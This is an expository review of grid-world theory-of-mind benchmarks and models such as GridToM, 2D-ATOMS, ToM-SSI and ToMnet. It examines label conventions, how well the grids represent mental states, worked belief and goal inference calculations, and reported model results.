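White always knows where it is, which simplifies the second-order rule. Whenever white judges that yellow can see it, white believes that yellow knows white's current position. Otherwise, white's belief about yellow's belief stays the same. White makes this judgement as it leaves the red room, by looking at the green door. If the door is open, white concludes that yellow is watching.

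Li and colleagues make this conclusion false by having yellow open or close the door at the moment white looks at it. In one variant, white sees a closed door, but yellow opens it at that instant and sees white leave. White thinks yellow still believes white is in the red room, but yellow knows white has left. In the other variant, white sees an open door, but yellow closes it at that instant and doesn't see white leave, so white wrongly thinks yellow knows.

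Because white cannot notice the change, its second-order belief depends only on how the door looked. The paper's appendix shows an example of each variant and two true-belief examples in which the door does not change.

| What white sees | What yellow does at that instant | Yellow's belief at the end | White's belief about yellow's belief, by the rule | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green door open | nothing | purple room | purple room | red room |
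| green door closed | nothing | red room | red room | purple room |
| green door closed | opens it | purple room | red room | red room |
| green door open | closes it | red room | purple room | purple room |

The printed answers to the two true-belief examples, in the upper half of the table, are swapped. White sees a closed door whether yellow does nothing or secretly opens it. White has the same evidence in both cases, so its belief must be the same, yet one printed answer is purple and the other is red.

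This is probably a mistake in the appendix, not in the answers used for scoring. The twelve people Li and colleagues tested with both video and text agreed with the scored answers on 99.9% of the second-order true-belief items, which would be very unlikely if those answers were reversed. Anyone who reuses the dataset should still check the labels against the rule.

The simultaneous event also depends on white looking at the green door only once. If the door is still in view one time step later, white sees that it has changed and can correct its judgement. The script must therefore keep the door out of white's sight for the rest of the walk to the purple room, or disregard what white sees there. In Ma and colleagues' test, the second-order false belief doesn't depend on exact timing, because Green is already shut in Room 2 when Red finds the ball.

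### An agent as the thing that moves

Tracking an agent has a practical advantage over tracking a ball, because White appears as a triangle in every frame, while a ball in MultiGrid disappears from view when an agent carries it.

The disadvantage is that agents move on their own. A marble stays in its basket unless someone takes it out, so Sally has good reason to expect it there. Yellow has just seen white walk into a room and has no comparable reason to expect white to stay, but the belief rule treats both cases alike.

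In the printed example, yellow has entered the green room by frame 19, and the video ends at frame 36. If yellow assumes a 5% chance in each of the 17 remaining frames that white leaves the red room for good, the probability that white is still there at the end is 0.95¹⁷, or about 0.42. The remaining 0.58 is divided between the corridor and the purple room. If yellow expects white to cross the corridor quickly, purple is a more reasonable guess than red.

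A model could answer "purple" in a false-belief scene for two reasons. It might have failed to separate yellow's knowledge from its own information, or it might have attributed to yellow a sensible expectation about how agents behave. The answer is scored as wrong in both cases. The second reason is less likely in Ma and colleagues' test because their ball cannot move by itself, although Red might suspect Green of moving it.

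### What an open door reveals

The true-belief control makes a strong assumption about sight. When the yellow agent leaves its door open, it "can see everything happening outside the green room", according to the scene's caption. Ma and colleagues use a similar convention, in which agents see everything in their own room and can see the other rooms through open doors.

In the MultiGrid software, however, the default 7 × 7 view covers at most 49 of the 70 tiles in a GridToM map, even with no walls in the way. A larger view setting would let the agent see further ahead and to the sides, but not behind it.

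This matters because yellow enters the room through the doorway with its back to the corridor. It has to turn around to close the door, but it has no need to turn if it leaves the door open. If it kept facing into the room, then under the software's rule it would miss white's whole journey. The true-belief control would then be a second false-belief scene, and its correct answer would be red.

People seem to have had trouble with the convention too. Li and colleagues' participants first learned that closed doors block an agent's perception. When shown the video without the text, they got 99.8% of the first-order false-belief items right but only 84.6% of the true-belief controls. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to situations that contradict physical intuition, such as "omniscient visibility through a doorway". On this account, some participants judged what yellow could see from where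 it stood and reached a different answer from the official one.

An experimenter could avoid the conflict by using the visibility mask at every time step to record who saw what. In the control, the script would have to make yellow face the door and keep white's route within yellow's field of view. The answers would then agree with the software, but the scenes would be harder to design, and anyone judging them from the picture would need to know the exact shape of an agent's view. With the simple convention, nobody has to work out fields of view, but the experimenter has to tell the subject about the convention.

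Li and colleagues tell the models in the captions what an agent cannot see, instead of only giving a general rule that closed doors block sight. After describing how yellow closes its door, the caption adds that yellow therefore cannot see anything outside. The model doesn't have to work out that closed doors block sight, or that this door was closed at the time that mattered. It only has to infer that yellow doesn't know what happened outside and so keeps its old belief. The second-order captions also explain in brackets what yellow really saw at the critical moment, which the model must leave out of white's belief.

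The prompts of Ma and colleagues include a general statement about sight, such as whether agents can see into adjacent rooms. The model must combine this with the list of actions to work out whether Red's door was shut when the ball moved. The task therefore requires the model to infer both what an agent perceives and what it believes, so when a model fails, the experimenter can't easily tell which inference went wrong.

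GridToM's video-only condition removes the captions, including the statement that an open door reveals everything, so a model has to infer who saw what from the frames alone. It receives seven frames instead of the full 40 or so, four from key moments and three from in between. A wrong answer to a true-belief item in this condition may come from failing to track yellow's belief or from reasonably assuming that yellow could not see round the corner.

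### What a stipulated belief is worth

The agents in these scenes do not have beliefs. In GridToM, a search algorithm plans their paths, and yellow's belief exists only as an answer in the annotations. Yellow never looks for white, so none of its actions depend on the belief, and nothing in the scene could show that the answer is wrong.

This alone is a weak objection to the test, because Sally is a puppet and has no beliefs either. The experimenter stipulates what she thinks in the same way. But children have years of experience with people who leave rooms and come back, and they readily treat Sally as such a person. It is less clear what a coloured triangle can see or expect, so the answer depends more on the experimenter's conventions.

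A simulated agent can also act on the belief it is assigned. Nguyen and colleagues used an early version of Minigrid to build scenes where an agent starts in a room with keys, passes through a room of distracting balls, and reaches a box whose colour shows which key it needs. The program may swap the keys while the agent is away. When the agent returns to the key room, it acts on the old position it has stored. The observer sees only the room the agent is in and must predict which tiles the agent will visit next.

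The correct prediction is whatever the agent goes on to do. The stored belief helps cause that behaviour, so the answer no longer depends only on a label. The observer also has to learn how far the agent can see, because some agents see 3 × 3 tiles and others 5 × 5. An agent that can see the swapped keys from the doorway will correct its belief sooner.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that research of this kind has to begin with simulated agents. Any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who walks past a café may think it is closed or may not want coffee. Records of real people's movements do not include the beliefs and desires behind them. So when a system predicts such movements well, nobody can tell whether it inferred what people believe or learned some regularity in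 their behaviour that goes along with their beliefs.

Their own simulation has pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of destinations it believes are open. All 24 are open, so the only possible false belief is that an open place is closed. The pedestrian picks a type of activity, chooses a destination from its list, and takes a nearly shortest route. Doering and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the preferences, beliefs and destination from the pedestrian's past and present routes.

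The results support the paper's argument in a way that prediction scores alone could not. When the researchers removed the part of the network that infers beliefs, its accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. A system can evidently predict where agents will go about equally well without explicitly estimating their beliefs.

Because the pedestrians' beliefs are known, as they would not be in data from real people, researchers can also measure how well the full network recovers them. It classified 76.1% of the open-or-closed beliefs correctly. A program that always answered "open" would get at least 19 out of 24 right, or 79%, because a pedestrian wrongly believes at most 5 of the 24 destinations to be closed. The network does better than that program, scoring 33.3% to its zero, on a measure that covers only the false beliefs and combines how many of them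 it finds with how often it raises a false alarm.

Doering and colleagues assume that beliefs and desires produce behaviour, that beliefs stay fixed during an episode, and that agents act almost rationally. They show that a network can recover beliefs after training on labelled examples, but they do not claim that behaviour alone is enough to identify those beliefs. Matching the label also does not show how a model reached its answer. In GridToM, for instance, a model can get the first-order answer from the state of yellow's door alone.

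GridToM's labels also support a narrower conclusion than those of the pedestrian simulation. The network of Doering and colleagues recovers something that helped to cause the behaviour when it matches a label, whereas a language model that matches a GridToM label has given the answer that follows from the experimenter's rule about how seeing leads to believing. The test is still useful, because a model that can't apply this rule to two triangles and a door is unlikely to work out the beliefs of people, which follow no such simple rule.

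For real people, Doering and colleagues propose using indirect evidence instead of labels. For example, if commuters change their route only after an operator announces a disruption, the timing indicates when they came to believe the line was closed. Such signals are unreliable for any one person but may be usable across many people.

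## Which mental states a grid can represent, and which it cannot

Closed doors and limited views let an experimenter set up false beliefs about where something is. Ma and colleagues built Minigrid tasks for every category in the Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS) taxonomy, and concluded that a simple 2D grid world is enough for tests "covering all mental states from ATOMS". Li and colleagues repeat this claim as already demonstrated, although their own dataset tests only beliefs. The claim is true in the sense that each category has at least one task, but in some of these tasks the mental state exists only in the wording of the prompt and doesn't change what an agent does on the grid.

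### The ATOMS taxonomy

Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues derived ATOMS from tests that psychologists had used with children aged 0 to 5 (*Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, 2020). They found 220 distinct tests in 830 studies published from 1983 to 2019 and sorted them by what a child has to understand. This gave seven categories and a separate group for tests that combine several of these.

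| Category | Example of what the child has to understand | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Someone who did not see an object move has a false belief about where it is | 75.5% |
| Emotions | People may hide what they feel | 23.9% |
| Desires | Two people may want different things | 21.4% |
| Knowledge | Someone who has not looked may not know | 19.6% |
| Percepts | Another person may see something different | 11.7% |
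| Intentions | The same action can serve different intentions | 4.3% |
| Non-literal communication | Someone may say something untrue as a joke or to spare another's feelings | 3.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many studies used several tests. Beaudoin and colleagues divide the categories into 39 abilities. Ma and colleagues have nine tasks, two each for beliefs and intentions and one for each of the other categories, so the tasks cover only some of these abilities. Ma and colleagues call their case studies far from exhaustive.

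ATOMS itself has limits. Beaudoin and colleagues left out early skills such as gaze following, which most researchers regard as forerunners of theory of mind. They also left out empathy, cooperation, moral reasoning, and the recognition of emotion in faces and voices. Children's understanding of sarcasm and social gaffes keeps developing through adolescence, so even a grid that covered all of ATOMS would cover only the early part of human theory of mind, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

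The categories overlap. In one test, Ella the elephant is happy to see a can of her favourite drink because she doesn't know that someone has replaced the contents. Beaudoin and colleagues classify this as a belief test, although the child also has to understand a desire and an emotion. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) points out that many tests involve several categories and labels each test with all that apply. The grid tasks also overlap, since several depend on what an agent has seen, whatever their official category.

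### Seven tasks besides belief

Apart from the two belief tasks, in which one agent moves a ball behind another's back, Ma and colleagues built the following.

| Category | What happens on the grid | What the model has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, short-term | An agent walks towards one of two objects, and the path stops partway | Its next action: left, right or forward |
| Intention, long-term | An agent has to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach an object, and the path stops partway | Which of the three subgoals it is pursuing |
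| Desire | An agent picks up three objects in a world that has three of each of two types | Which type it prefers, if either |
| Percepts | An agent goes past obstacles to a goal in another room | Whether it sees 3 tiles ahead or infinitely many |
| Knowledge | An agent has to collect two objects from two of four rooms and knows in advance where only one of them is | Whether it already knew where a given object was |
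| Non-literal communication | An agent has to visit every object, visits only some, and claims to have visited a particular one | Whether it is telling the truth |
| Emotion | One agent pushes another into a lake, an observer sees it or doesn't, and sometimes a helper pulls the victim out | How the observer feels about the pusher or the helper |

Ma and colleagues used shortest-path planners to generate the paths for the two intention tasks and a rule-based planner for the knowledge task. For the desire task, they trained agents by reinforcement learning. In half of the episodes, one type of object earned ten times the reward of the other, and in the rest both types earned the same. For the percept task, they collected 100 paths by hand from agents whose view was either 3 × 3 tiles or 101 × 101 tiles, which is effectively unlimited.

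Ma and colleagues tested 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 text items for each of ten tasks, one of which checked whether the model could follow movements. According to their poster, GPT-4 averaged 60.9%, or 65.7% when the prompt included a solved example. GPT-3.5 averaged 54.1%, but only 50.1% with a solved example and 51.2% when asked to reason step by step. Seven of the tasks offer two choices and three offer three, so guessing would score about 45% on average.

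GPT-4 did well on long-term intention, answering 91% correctly without an example and 96% with one. Both models had trouble with preferences, limited perception, missing knowledge and second-order beliefs.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because both models predate reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026). The dataset, *2D-ATOMS* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023), is public, but nobody appears to have published results for later models on it.

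Later results on other tests with the same category names cannot replace results from grids. In *CoMMET* (2026), almost all the language models, including small ones, were perfect at choosing which of two objects a child in a story prefers. Inferring a preference from a list of moves is a different problem, because the model has to reconstruct which objects the agent passed by and how far the agent went out of its way.

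### States that change what an agent does

To check whether a grid expresses a mental state, researchers can change only that state in the program and see whether the agent behaves differently. Percepts, knowledge, desires and intentions pass this check.

In the percept task, an agent that sees only three tiles ahead will sometimes walk into a dead end that an agent with an unlimited view would avoid. But on maps where the obvious route is also the right one, both agents take the same path, so an observer can't tell them apart. An experimenter who collects the paths by hand can at least leave out such cases.

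The knowledge task has a similar difficulty. An agent that knows where an object is goes straight to the right room, and one that doesn't has to search. But if the object is equally likely to be in any of three unexplored rooms, an ignorant agent picks the right room first a third of the time, and its path looks the same as that of an agent that knew. If half the agents know, an observer who judges that every agent taking a direct route knew, and that every agent that searched didn't, is right in 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 83% of cases. No observer can do better from the path alone. An experimenter who keeps the ambiguous paths should compare a model's accuracy with this ceiling, not with 100%.

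Grid worlds represent desires as rewards. An agent that earns ten times as much for blue balls as for white ones will go past a nearby white ball to reach a blue one, while an agent with no preference takes whichever is closest. Two agents with different rewards can also represent two people who want different things. But a reward captures only part of a human desire. Ma and colleagues note that people's desires usually carry emotion and do not always lead to a commitment to act.

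Intentions involve commitment, but the long-term task represents this only weakly. The agent must fetch a key to unlock the door, then go through the door to reach the object. The layout fixes this order, so the agent's current subgoal depends on how far it has got, not on any choice it has made. This may be one reason GPT-4 scored so well. The short-term task involves a real choice between two objects, but it is also simple enough to solve exactly.

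### Inferring a goal from four actions

Baker and colleagues applied a method called inverse planning to the walkers looking for food trucks. For a small room, the whole calculation fits on a page.

In an example room of 5 × 5 floor tiles, (*x*, *y*) means column *x* from the left and row *y* from the top. An agent stands in the top left corner, at (1, 1), facing right. A key lies in the top right corner, at (5, 1), and a box in the bottom right corner, at (5, 5). The agent can see everything and wants to reach one of the two objects, which means standing next to it and facing it. The observer initially assigns each goal a probability of 0.5.

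Let *d*(*s*, *g*) be the smallest number of actions that takes the agent from state *s* to goal *g*. Suppose that it chooses between turning left, turning right and moving forward with probability

P(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ 2^(−*d*(*s*′, *g*))

where *s*′ is the state after action *a*. Of two actions, one that leaves the agent a step further from its goal is therefore half as likely.

If the agent wants the key, moving forward leaves two more actions, and turning either way leaves four. The weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, so it moves forward with probability 2/3. If it wants the box, moving forward or turning right leaves eight actions and turning left leaves ten, so it moves forward with probability 4/9. A first step forward is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the agent wants the key, and the probability that it wants the key rises to 0.60.

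| Action | Probability if it wants the key | Probability if it wants the box | Observer's probability for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.50 |
| forward | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0.60 |
| forward | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0.69 |
| turn right | 1/6 | 4/9 | 0.46 |
| forward | 1/11 | 2/3 | 0.10 |

The right turn leaves the observer undecided, because this agent makes mistakes fairly often. The agent's next step, down the room, is much stronger evidence.

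The result depends on how strongly the agent avoids extra steps. If each extra step makes an action ten times less likely instead of half as likely, the right turn alone lowers the probability of the key to 0.07. The calculation is exact only if the observer knows how the agent chooses its actions. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, raise this objection to using Baker and colleagues' model in a robot, and add that working backwards through such a model can require heavy computation.

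This room has 23 free tiles and four directions, which makes only 92 states, so a simple search can quickly find the distance from each state to each goal. An experimenter can then work out how much evidence each path contains and what an ideal observer would answer. The same calculation can identify faulty questions. At the start, for example, an agent that wants the box has two equally good actions, so "which action comes next?" has two right answers. Ma and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by stopping their paths near the point where the routes to the two objects separate, but never exactly there. In their printed example, the agent turns to face a key on the next tile and then turns away from it. The second action almost rules out the key, and the rest of the problem is to follow the agent's route to a box.

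One path can fit several combinations of belief and desire, an ambiguity that Doering and colleagues described and that more computing power can't remove. Suppose the box is in the bottom corner, but the agent can't see the far corners and may have the locations of the box and the key swapped. If one agent in ten makes this mistake, and equal numbers want the key and the box, an agent heading for the bottom corner wants the box with a probability of 0.9, a figure that comes entirely from the assumed rate of mistakes.

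### Emotions and lies

In the lake scene, Red pushes Yellow into the water, White either sees this or doesn't, and Red then approaches White. Nothing White does depends on what it feels, so every tile would hold the same numbers whether White were furious, frightened or amused. The grid therefore doesn't represent White's feelings, although it can represent percepts and goals.

In the paper's appendix, the expected answer is that an observer who saw the push is angry with the pusher, but on the researchers' poster, White is frightened. Both emotions are reasonable, and the grid contains no evidence favouring one over the other.

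The grid determines whether White saw the push. The model has to work this out and then apply the common knowledge that people react badly to seeing someone pushed into a lake. This second step depends on the prompt's wording, because Minigrid's standard objects do not include water and none of its standard actions pushes another agent. If the prompt described the same movement as Red helping Yellow into a boat, the expected feeling would change, although the agents would end up on the same tiles. In the knowledge task, by contrast, an experimenter could rename every object and the answers would stay the same.

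Beaudoin and colleagues distinguish theory of mind from what they call situation understanding, such as inferring that people dressed in black at a cemetery are sad. The lake scene seems closer to situation understanding. But ATOMS includes 19 tests in which children infer emotions from situations that typically cause them, so the same objection applies to some of the children's tests.

The task on lying also depends on a sentence added to the episode. The program picks an object at random and has the agent claim to have visited it. The model judges whether the claim is true by comparing it with the list of positions, and doesn't need to consider why anyone would lie. ATOMS distinguishes between lying to get out of trouble, lying to spare someone's feelings, and saying something false without knowing it, but all three would get the same answer in this task.

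A grid could represent deception. Suppose an agent earns a reward only if a rival goes to the wrong room. It might close a door to hide a ball, or walk towards an empty room while the rival is watching and double back once the rival has gone. Its behaviour would then depend on what the rival can see and what it believes, and an observer could infer the deception from its actions. Irony and humour are much harder to represent this way, because they depend on a difference between what words literally mean and what the speaker means by them.

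Earlier researchers mostly used grids for the mental states that grids can represent well. Of the 21 earlier benchmarks Ma and colleagues reviewed, three used 2D grids, and these covered beliefs, intentions, desires and knowledge. The five benchmarks that included emotions used written text, cartoons or photographs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which updates Ma and colleagues' table, adds a search-and-rescue grid task that covers beliefs, knowledge and percepts but not emotions.

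### Faces, gaze and gesture

An experimenter can give an agent an emotion that affects its behaviour. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a game in which a person plays against an agent with a built-in model of frustration. In a grid version, a counter could record how often the agent finds a door locked and make it give up after the third time. An observer who had kept count could predict when the agent would stop. It is debatable whether such a counter deserves the name "frustration", but the experimenter would be stipulating the emotion much as they would a belief.

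A grid can represent each agent's facial expression with one more number, but a model that reads "angry" from a tile has only read a label. Expressions become useful when they can differ from what the agent feels. For example, an agent could show a calm face while a separate anger variable made it avoid another agent, and the observer would have to notice the mismatch. Hidden emotions are the most widely used emotion test in the review by Beaudoin and colleagues, appearing in 107 studies.

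To represent gaze, a grid needs a gaze direction separate from the body's and an action that changes it. To represent pointing, it needs an action that marks a tile. Both are easy to program, but the other agents also have to respond to them. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark that treats speech, movement, gaze and facial expression as separate channels and measures whether an agent's signals affect what a second agent chooses to do. The same measure would work in a grid. A grid would still lack the difficulty of reading real signals, such as telling a deliberate glance from an idle one.

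### Doubt, error and accident

In a small world, an experimenter can easily replace an agent's stipulated belief with a probability for each possible state, but must then decide what probabilities the agent started with.

Questions that test whether a model understands an agent's doubt are harder to write. In *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025), one agent sees two others exchange a piece of information but is too far away to hear it. The model is given the information in its prompt, while the watching agent can work out only that it was one of two things. The model then has to choose which one the agent believes it was. If either answer counts as correct, a model that confuses the agent's knowledge with its own also gets the question right. Asking for a probability would avoid this. So would letting the agent use a step to check, since an agent that is sure has no reason to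 check.

Misperception is easy to add. A wrapper could change an object's code before the agent receives it, so that a distant ball sometimes looks like a key. This would allow a version of the tests in which children handle something that looks like something else. Beaudoin and colleagues found 16 such tests. The unexpected-contents test, which about half of the 830 studies used, needs no misperception. In this test, a familiar container holds something unusual. If blue boxes nearly always contain keys and one contains a ball, an agent that hasn't looked inside that box should expect a key.

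Human actions are often ambiguous because people slip, hesitate or fail. In Minigrid, the wrapper that sometimes replaces actions at random makes accidents possible. With it, an agent that intends something else toggles a door by accident with probability 0.1/6, or about 0.017. If one agent in five facing an open door wants to close it, and a door closes, the probability that this was an accident is

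(0.8 × 0.017) / (0.8 × 0.017 + 0.2 × 0.917) ≈ 0.07

A model could then be asked to judge whether an action was deliberate, as children do when someone breaks a cup. But people rely on speed, force and unfinished motion to make this judgment, and a grid action has none of these. Adding them would mean giving up the single discrete step, and with it much of the simplicity that makes exact calculation possible.

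### Conversation and social life

*ToM-SSI* is the most developed attempt to put communication into a grid. Up to four agents each know some of four pieces of information, such as the ingredients of a dish. An agent can move, tell others one thing it knows, or do both. Only agents within two steps of the speaker learn what was said, so the model being tested has to combine the map with the list of who knows what.

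Each scene has three questions, about a percept, a belief and an intention. In one example, a cook knows two ingredients and hears a third from a neighbour. The model has to say whether she heard it, which ingredient she thinks she still lacks, and whom she will approach next. The value of approaching another agent is the number of things she can learn from that agent plus the number she can share. One colleague can tell her the missing ingredient and lacks two that she knows, for a value of 3. Another can also tell her the missing ingredient but lacks only one, for a value of 2, so she should approach the first. Because each answer depends on the previous one, researchers can trace a wrong answer about the intention to the step where the model's reasoning failed.

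Agents can also have different attitudes to each other. Suppose Ann knows about bread, salad and tomato, Ben knows only about bread, and Cara knows about bread and salad. Ann wants Ben to learn something new but wants Cara to learn nothing new. Telling Ben about tomato would be risky because he might tell Cara. Ann should mention salad, the only item that is new to Ben and already known to Cara. She has to reason strategically about two minds at once, and the correct answer follows from the sets of facts each agent knows.

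Bortoletto and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, and found that the best did significantly worse than people. The models struggled both to infer what an agent perceives and to work out what it then believes.

The benchmark's messages are still far from conversation. An agent chooses one of four items, everyone in range understands it perfectly, and nobody can lie or hint. The agents' desires are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer them. The 121 social settings, such as a restaurant kitchen or a cooking class, change the names of things but not how the agents behave. An experimenter could let language models play the agents and talk freely, but then nobody could list every possible message, so the benchmark would lose its exact answers.

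A grid can represent norms and relationships only if actions have lasting consequences. In the lake scene, a helper earns White's respect, and the episode ends there. If it continued, White could share a key with the helper and refuse to open doors for Red. The observer could then infer White's attitude from its behaviour, without any word for an emotion. Simple moving scenes can show short relationships of this kind. A comparison table in *SoMi-ToM* (2025) lists an earlier benchmark, PHASE, whose 500 computer-generated videos show agents helping or hindering each other and test whether a model recognises their goals and relationship.

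A norm could work in the same way. Agents that enter someone else's room might lose the help of others for a while, and an observer could learn this rule by watching. But the experimenter can't easily build in the background knowledge that people bring to such situations. Recognising a social gaffe, for example, requires understanding what would embarrass someone and why. In a grid, that understanding has to come either from the experimenter's rules or from what a language model has already learned about people.

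## What agents trained in grid worlds learn about other agents

A network trained solely in grid worlds can learn about other agents only by watching them or from the rewards it earns while acting among them. In some experiments the network observes an agent and predicts that agent's actions, and in others it controls an agent that has to act on what others see or know.

### How ToMnet watches an agent

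ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, only observes other agents. In each trial, it receives some of an unfamiliar agent's past behaviour and predicts what that agent will do in a new grid. It consists of three smaller networks.

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The agent's past episodes | A short list of numbers, such as two or eight, that describes the agent |
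| Mental-state | The current episode so far and the character description | An 11 × 11 × 32 array that describes the agent's present state |
| Prediction | The current grid and both descriptions | Probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will take and the tiles it will visit |

Training adjusts all three of ToMnet's networks together to improve the final predictions, so the names "character" and "mental state" refer to the information each network receives. Training doesn't require the mental-state network to represent beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues needed separate tests to find out whether ToMnet's predictions reflected an agent's beliefs.

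Every grid is 11 × 11 tiles, with walls, objects and the agent in random positions. In most experiments the agent takes an object by walking onto it, and taking any of the four main objects ends the episode.

For the simplest agents, the random movers, the formula for what to expect after one observed move extends to *n* identical moves:

P(same move again) = (α + *n*) / (5α + *n*)

For the erratic agents (α = 3), this probability rises from 0.25 after one observation to 0.40 after five, and for the repetitive ones (α = 0.01), it rises from 0.96 to 0.99. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents of each kind, and its predictions came close to these ideal values. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because even an ideal observer gives the right move a probability of only 0.25 after one observation of an erratic agent.

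Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained one ToMnet on both kinds of agent, so it also had to infer which kind it was observing. A repetitive agent's second move matches its first with probability 0.96, and an erratic agent's does with probability 0.25. If both kinds are equally common, an agent that repeats its first move is repetitive with probability 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.25), or 0.79. ToMnet learned to adjust its predictions in this way without labels for the two kinds. The researchers consider this unsurprising, because neural networks can generally learn to approximate such inferences. They use the experiment to illustrate that reasoning about other agents begins as an inference problem.

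### Telling one agent from another

Later agents had goals. Each preferred one of four objects and received a small penalty for every step. For a fifth of them, the penalty was fifty times larger, so they usually took whatever object was closest. After processing an episode in which an agent walked a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object from anywhere in a new grid. When an agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted with less confidence that it would seek the same one again, which is reasonable because a short walk to a green object fits either a preference for green or a high step penalty.

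Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained neural networks to act in the grid and had ToMnet observe them. Some agents were blind, some saw the 5 × 5 tiles around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Every agent earned the most by reaching a star first and then its preferred object. The score below is the negative logarithm of the probability ToMnet gave the agent's actual next action, averaged over new agents, so lower is better. The last column converts the score back into a probability.

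| Information ToMnet could use | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Current grid only | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| Grid and mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Grid and character network | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Grid and both networks | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Grid and both networks, with descriptions of other agents | 2.02 | 0.13 |

When ToMnet received descriptions of agents other than the ones it was predicting, it did worse than an even guess among the five actions, which would give 0.20. Its predictions therefore relied heavily on what it had learned about the individual agent. The improvement from the mental-state network is harder to interpret, because an agent's last few moves can help predict the next one whether or not the observer models the agent's beliefs. A blind agent, for instance, keeps going until it hits a wall.

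ToMnet also found a difference that the researchers had not known about. With an added penalty that forced it to describe agents more compactly, it separated the sighted agents without memory into those that followed the walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise. These are the two classic ways to explore a maze without remembering it.

### Moving an object out of sight

An observer can ignore agents' beliefs and still predict most of their steps correctly, so average accuracy is little evidence that it recognises false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore changed the mazes so that the four other objects sometimes swapped places instantly when an agent reached the star. In the training mazes, the probability of a swap was 0.1. The agents had memory and a 5 × 5 view centred on themselves, so they could see changes up to two tiles away.

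For their version of the Sally-Anne test, the researchers built a scene in which the agent sees its preferred blue object, has to walk right to the star, and would then normally turn back left. They forced the agent along this path and measured how much a swap reduced its probability of turning back:

effect = [P(left | no swap) − P(left | swap)] / P(left | no swap)

If an agent turned back with probability 0.8 when nothing had moved and 0.2 after a swap, the effect would be 75%. A longer path put the blue object's old position out of view, so the agent could not see the swap.

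The agents became much less likely to turn back when they could see the swap, but their behaviour did not change when they could not. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted the same pattern, including that an agent would go back for an object that was no longer there. Rabinowitz and colleagues graph the size of the effect but give no percentages. The test agents came from ten separately trained networks that ToMnet had never observed, each used with four different preferences.

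They repeated the comparison in randomly generated mazes, measuring how much a swap changed an agent's action probabilities. The agents stopped responding once a swap was just outside their view, but the effect ToMnet predicted faded gradually with distance. ToMnet had learned roughly how far the agents see but not the exact boundary.

The researchers were most surprised that a ToMnet trained without swaps produced much the same curves. It can't have memorised how agents respond to swaps, although a rule that an agent's next move depends mainly on nearby tiles would explain part of the result. The rule would have to vary between agents, because when Rabinowitz and colleagues mixed agents whose fields of view ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 tiles, ToMnet used each agent's past behaviour to predict how far away a swap could be and still affect it. ToMnet also predicted that agents that had missed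 a swap would correct their course later.

The experiment requires running the same maze twice with one change between runs, and reading the agent's action probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many repetitions. Distance in tiles also determines whether the agent sees the change.

In a final experiment, the agents reported where they thought each object was, giving a probability for each of the 121 tiles and for the object being absent. ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. The reports came from the same memory that guided each agent's actions, unlike beliefs that an experimenter stipulates, but they did not cause those actions. ToMnet needed other agents' reports as training labels, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to the real world, where people rarely state their beliefs so fully.

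ToMnet had an unusual advantage because it observed the whole grid. It only had to disregard information the agent lacked, and never had to infer anything hidden from itself. Each grid contained only one agent, so the experiments could test whether ToMnet recognised an agent's false belief about an object, but not whether it could follow one agent's belief about another agent's belief.

### Competing for food

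An agent that has to act must use information about what others see to decide what to do, so describing what they see is not enough. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) based such a task on experiments with chimpanzees. A dominant chimpanzee usually gets any food that it and a subordinate can both reach. Subordinates in those experiments got more food when the dominant could not see one of the pieces, which suggests that they took account of its view.

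In the grid version, the learning agent plays the subordinate. The dominant stays in place, facing one of four directions, and sees everything that is not behind it. The subordinate earns 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. It also loses 0.1 points per time step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so it loses no more than 10 points by leaving the food alone. An agent that always ate would lose about as often as it gained, so the subordinate has to distinguish the two situations to earn a high reward.

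Labash and colleagues compared two ways of encoding the scene. An egocentric view shows everything relative to the agent's position and direction, while an allocentric view is a fixed map. Actions can also be relative ("move left") or fixed ("move north"). They first trained networks only to predict whether the dominant agent saw the food. Accuracy passed 90% after four passes through the data with the allocentric view, but reached only about 83% after twenty with the egocentric view.

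When the agents also had to walk to the food, the result reversed. Only the combination of egocentric view and relative actions worked well. That agent ate the food in 93.38% of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it should not have eaten. The other combinations did worse, and one took the safe food only 32.59% of the time. (The paper's text gives the fully fixed-map agent both that figure and 78.49%, so one of the two probably belongs to a different combination.)

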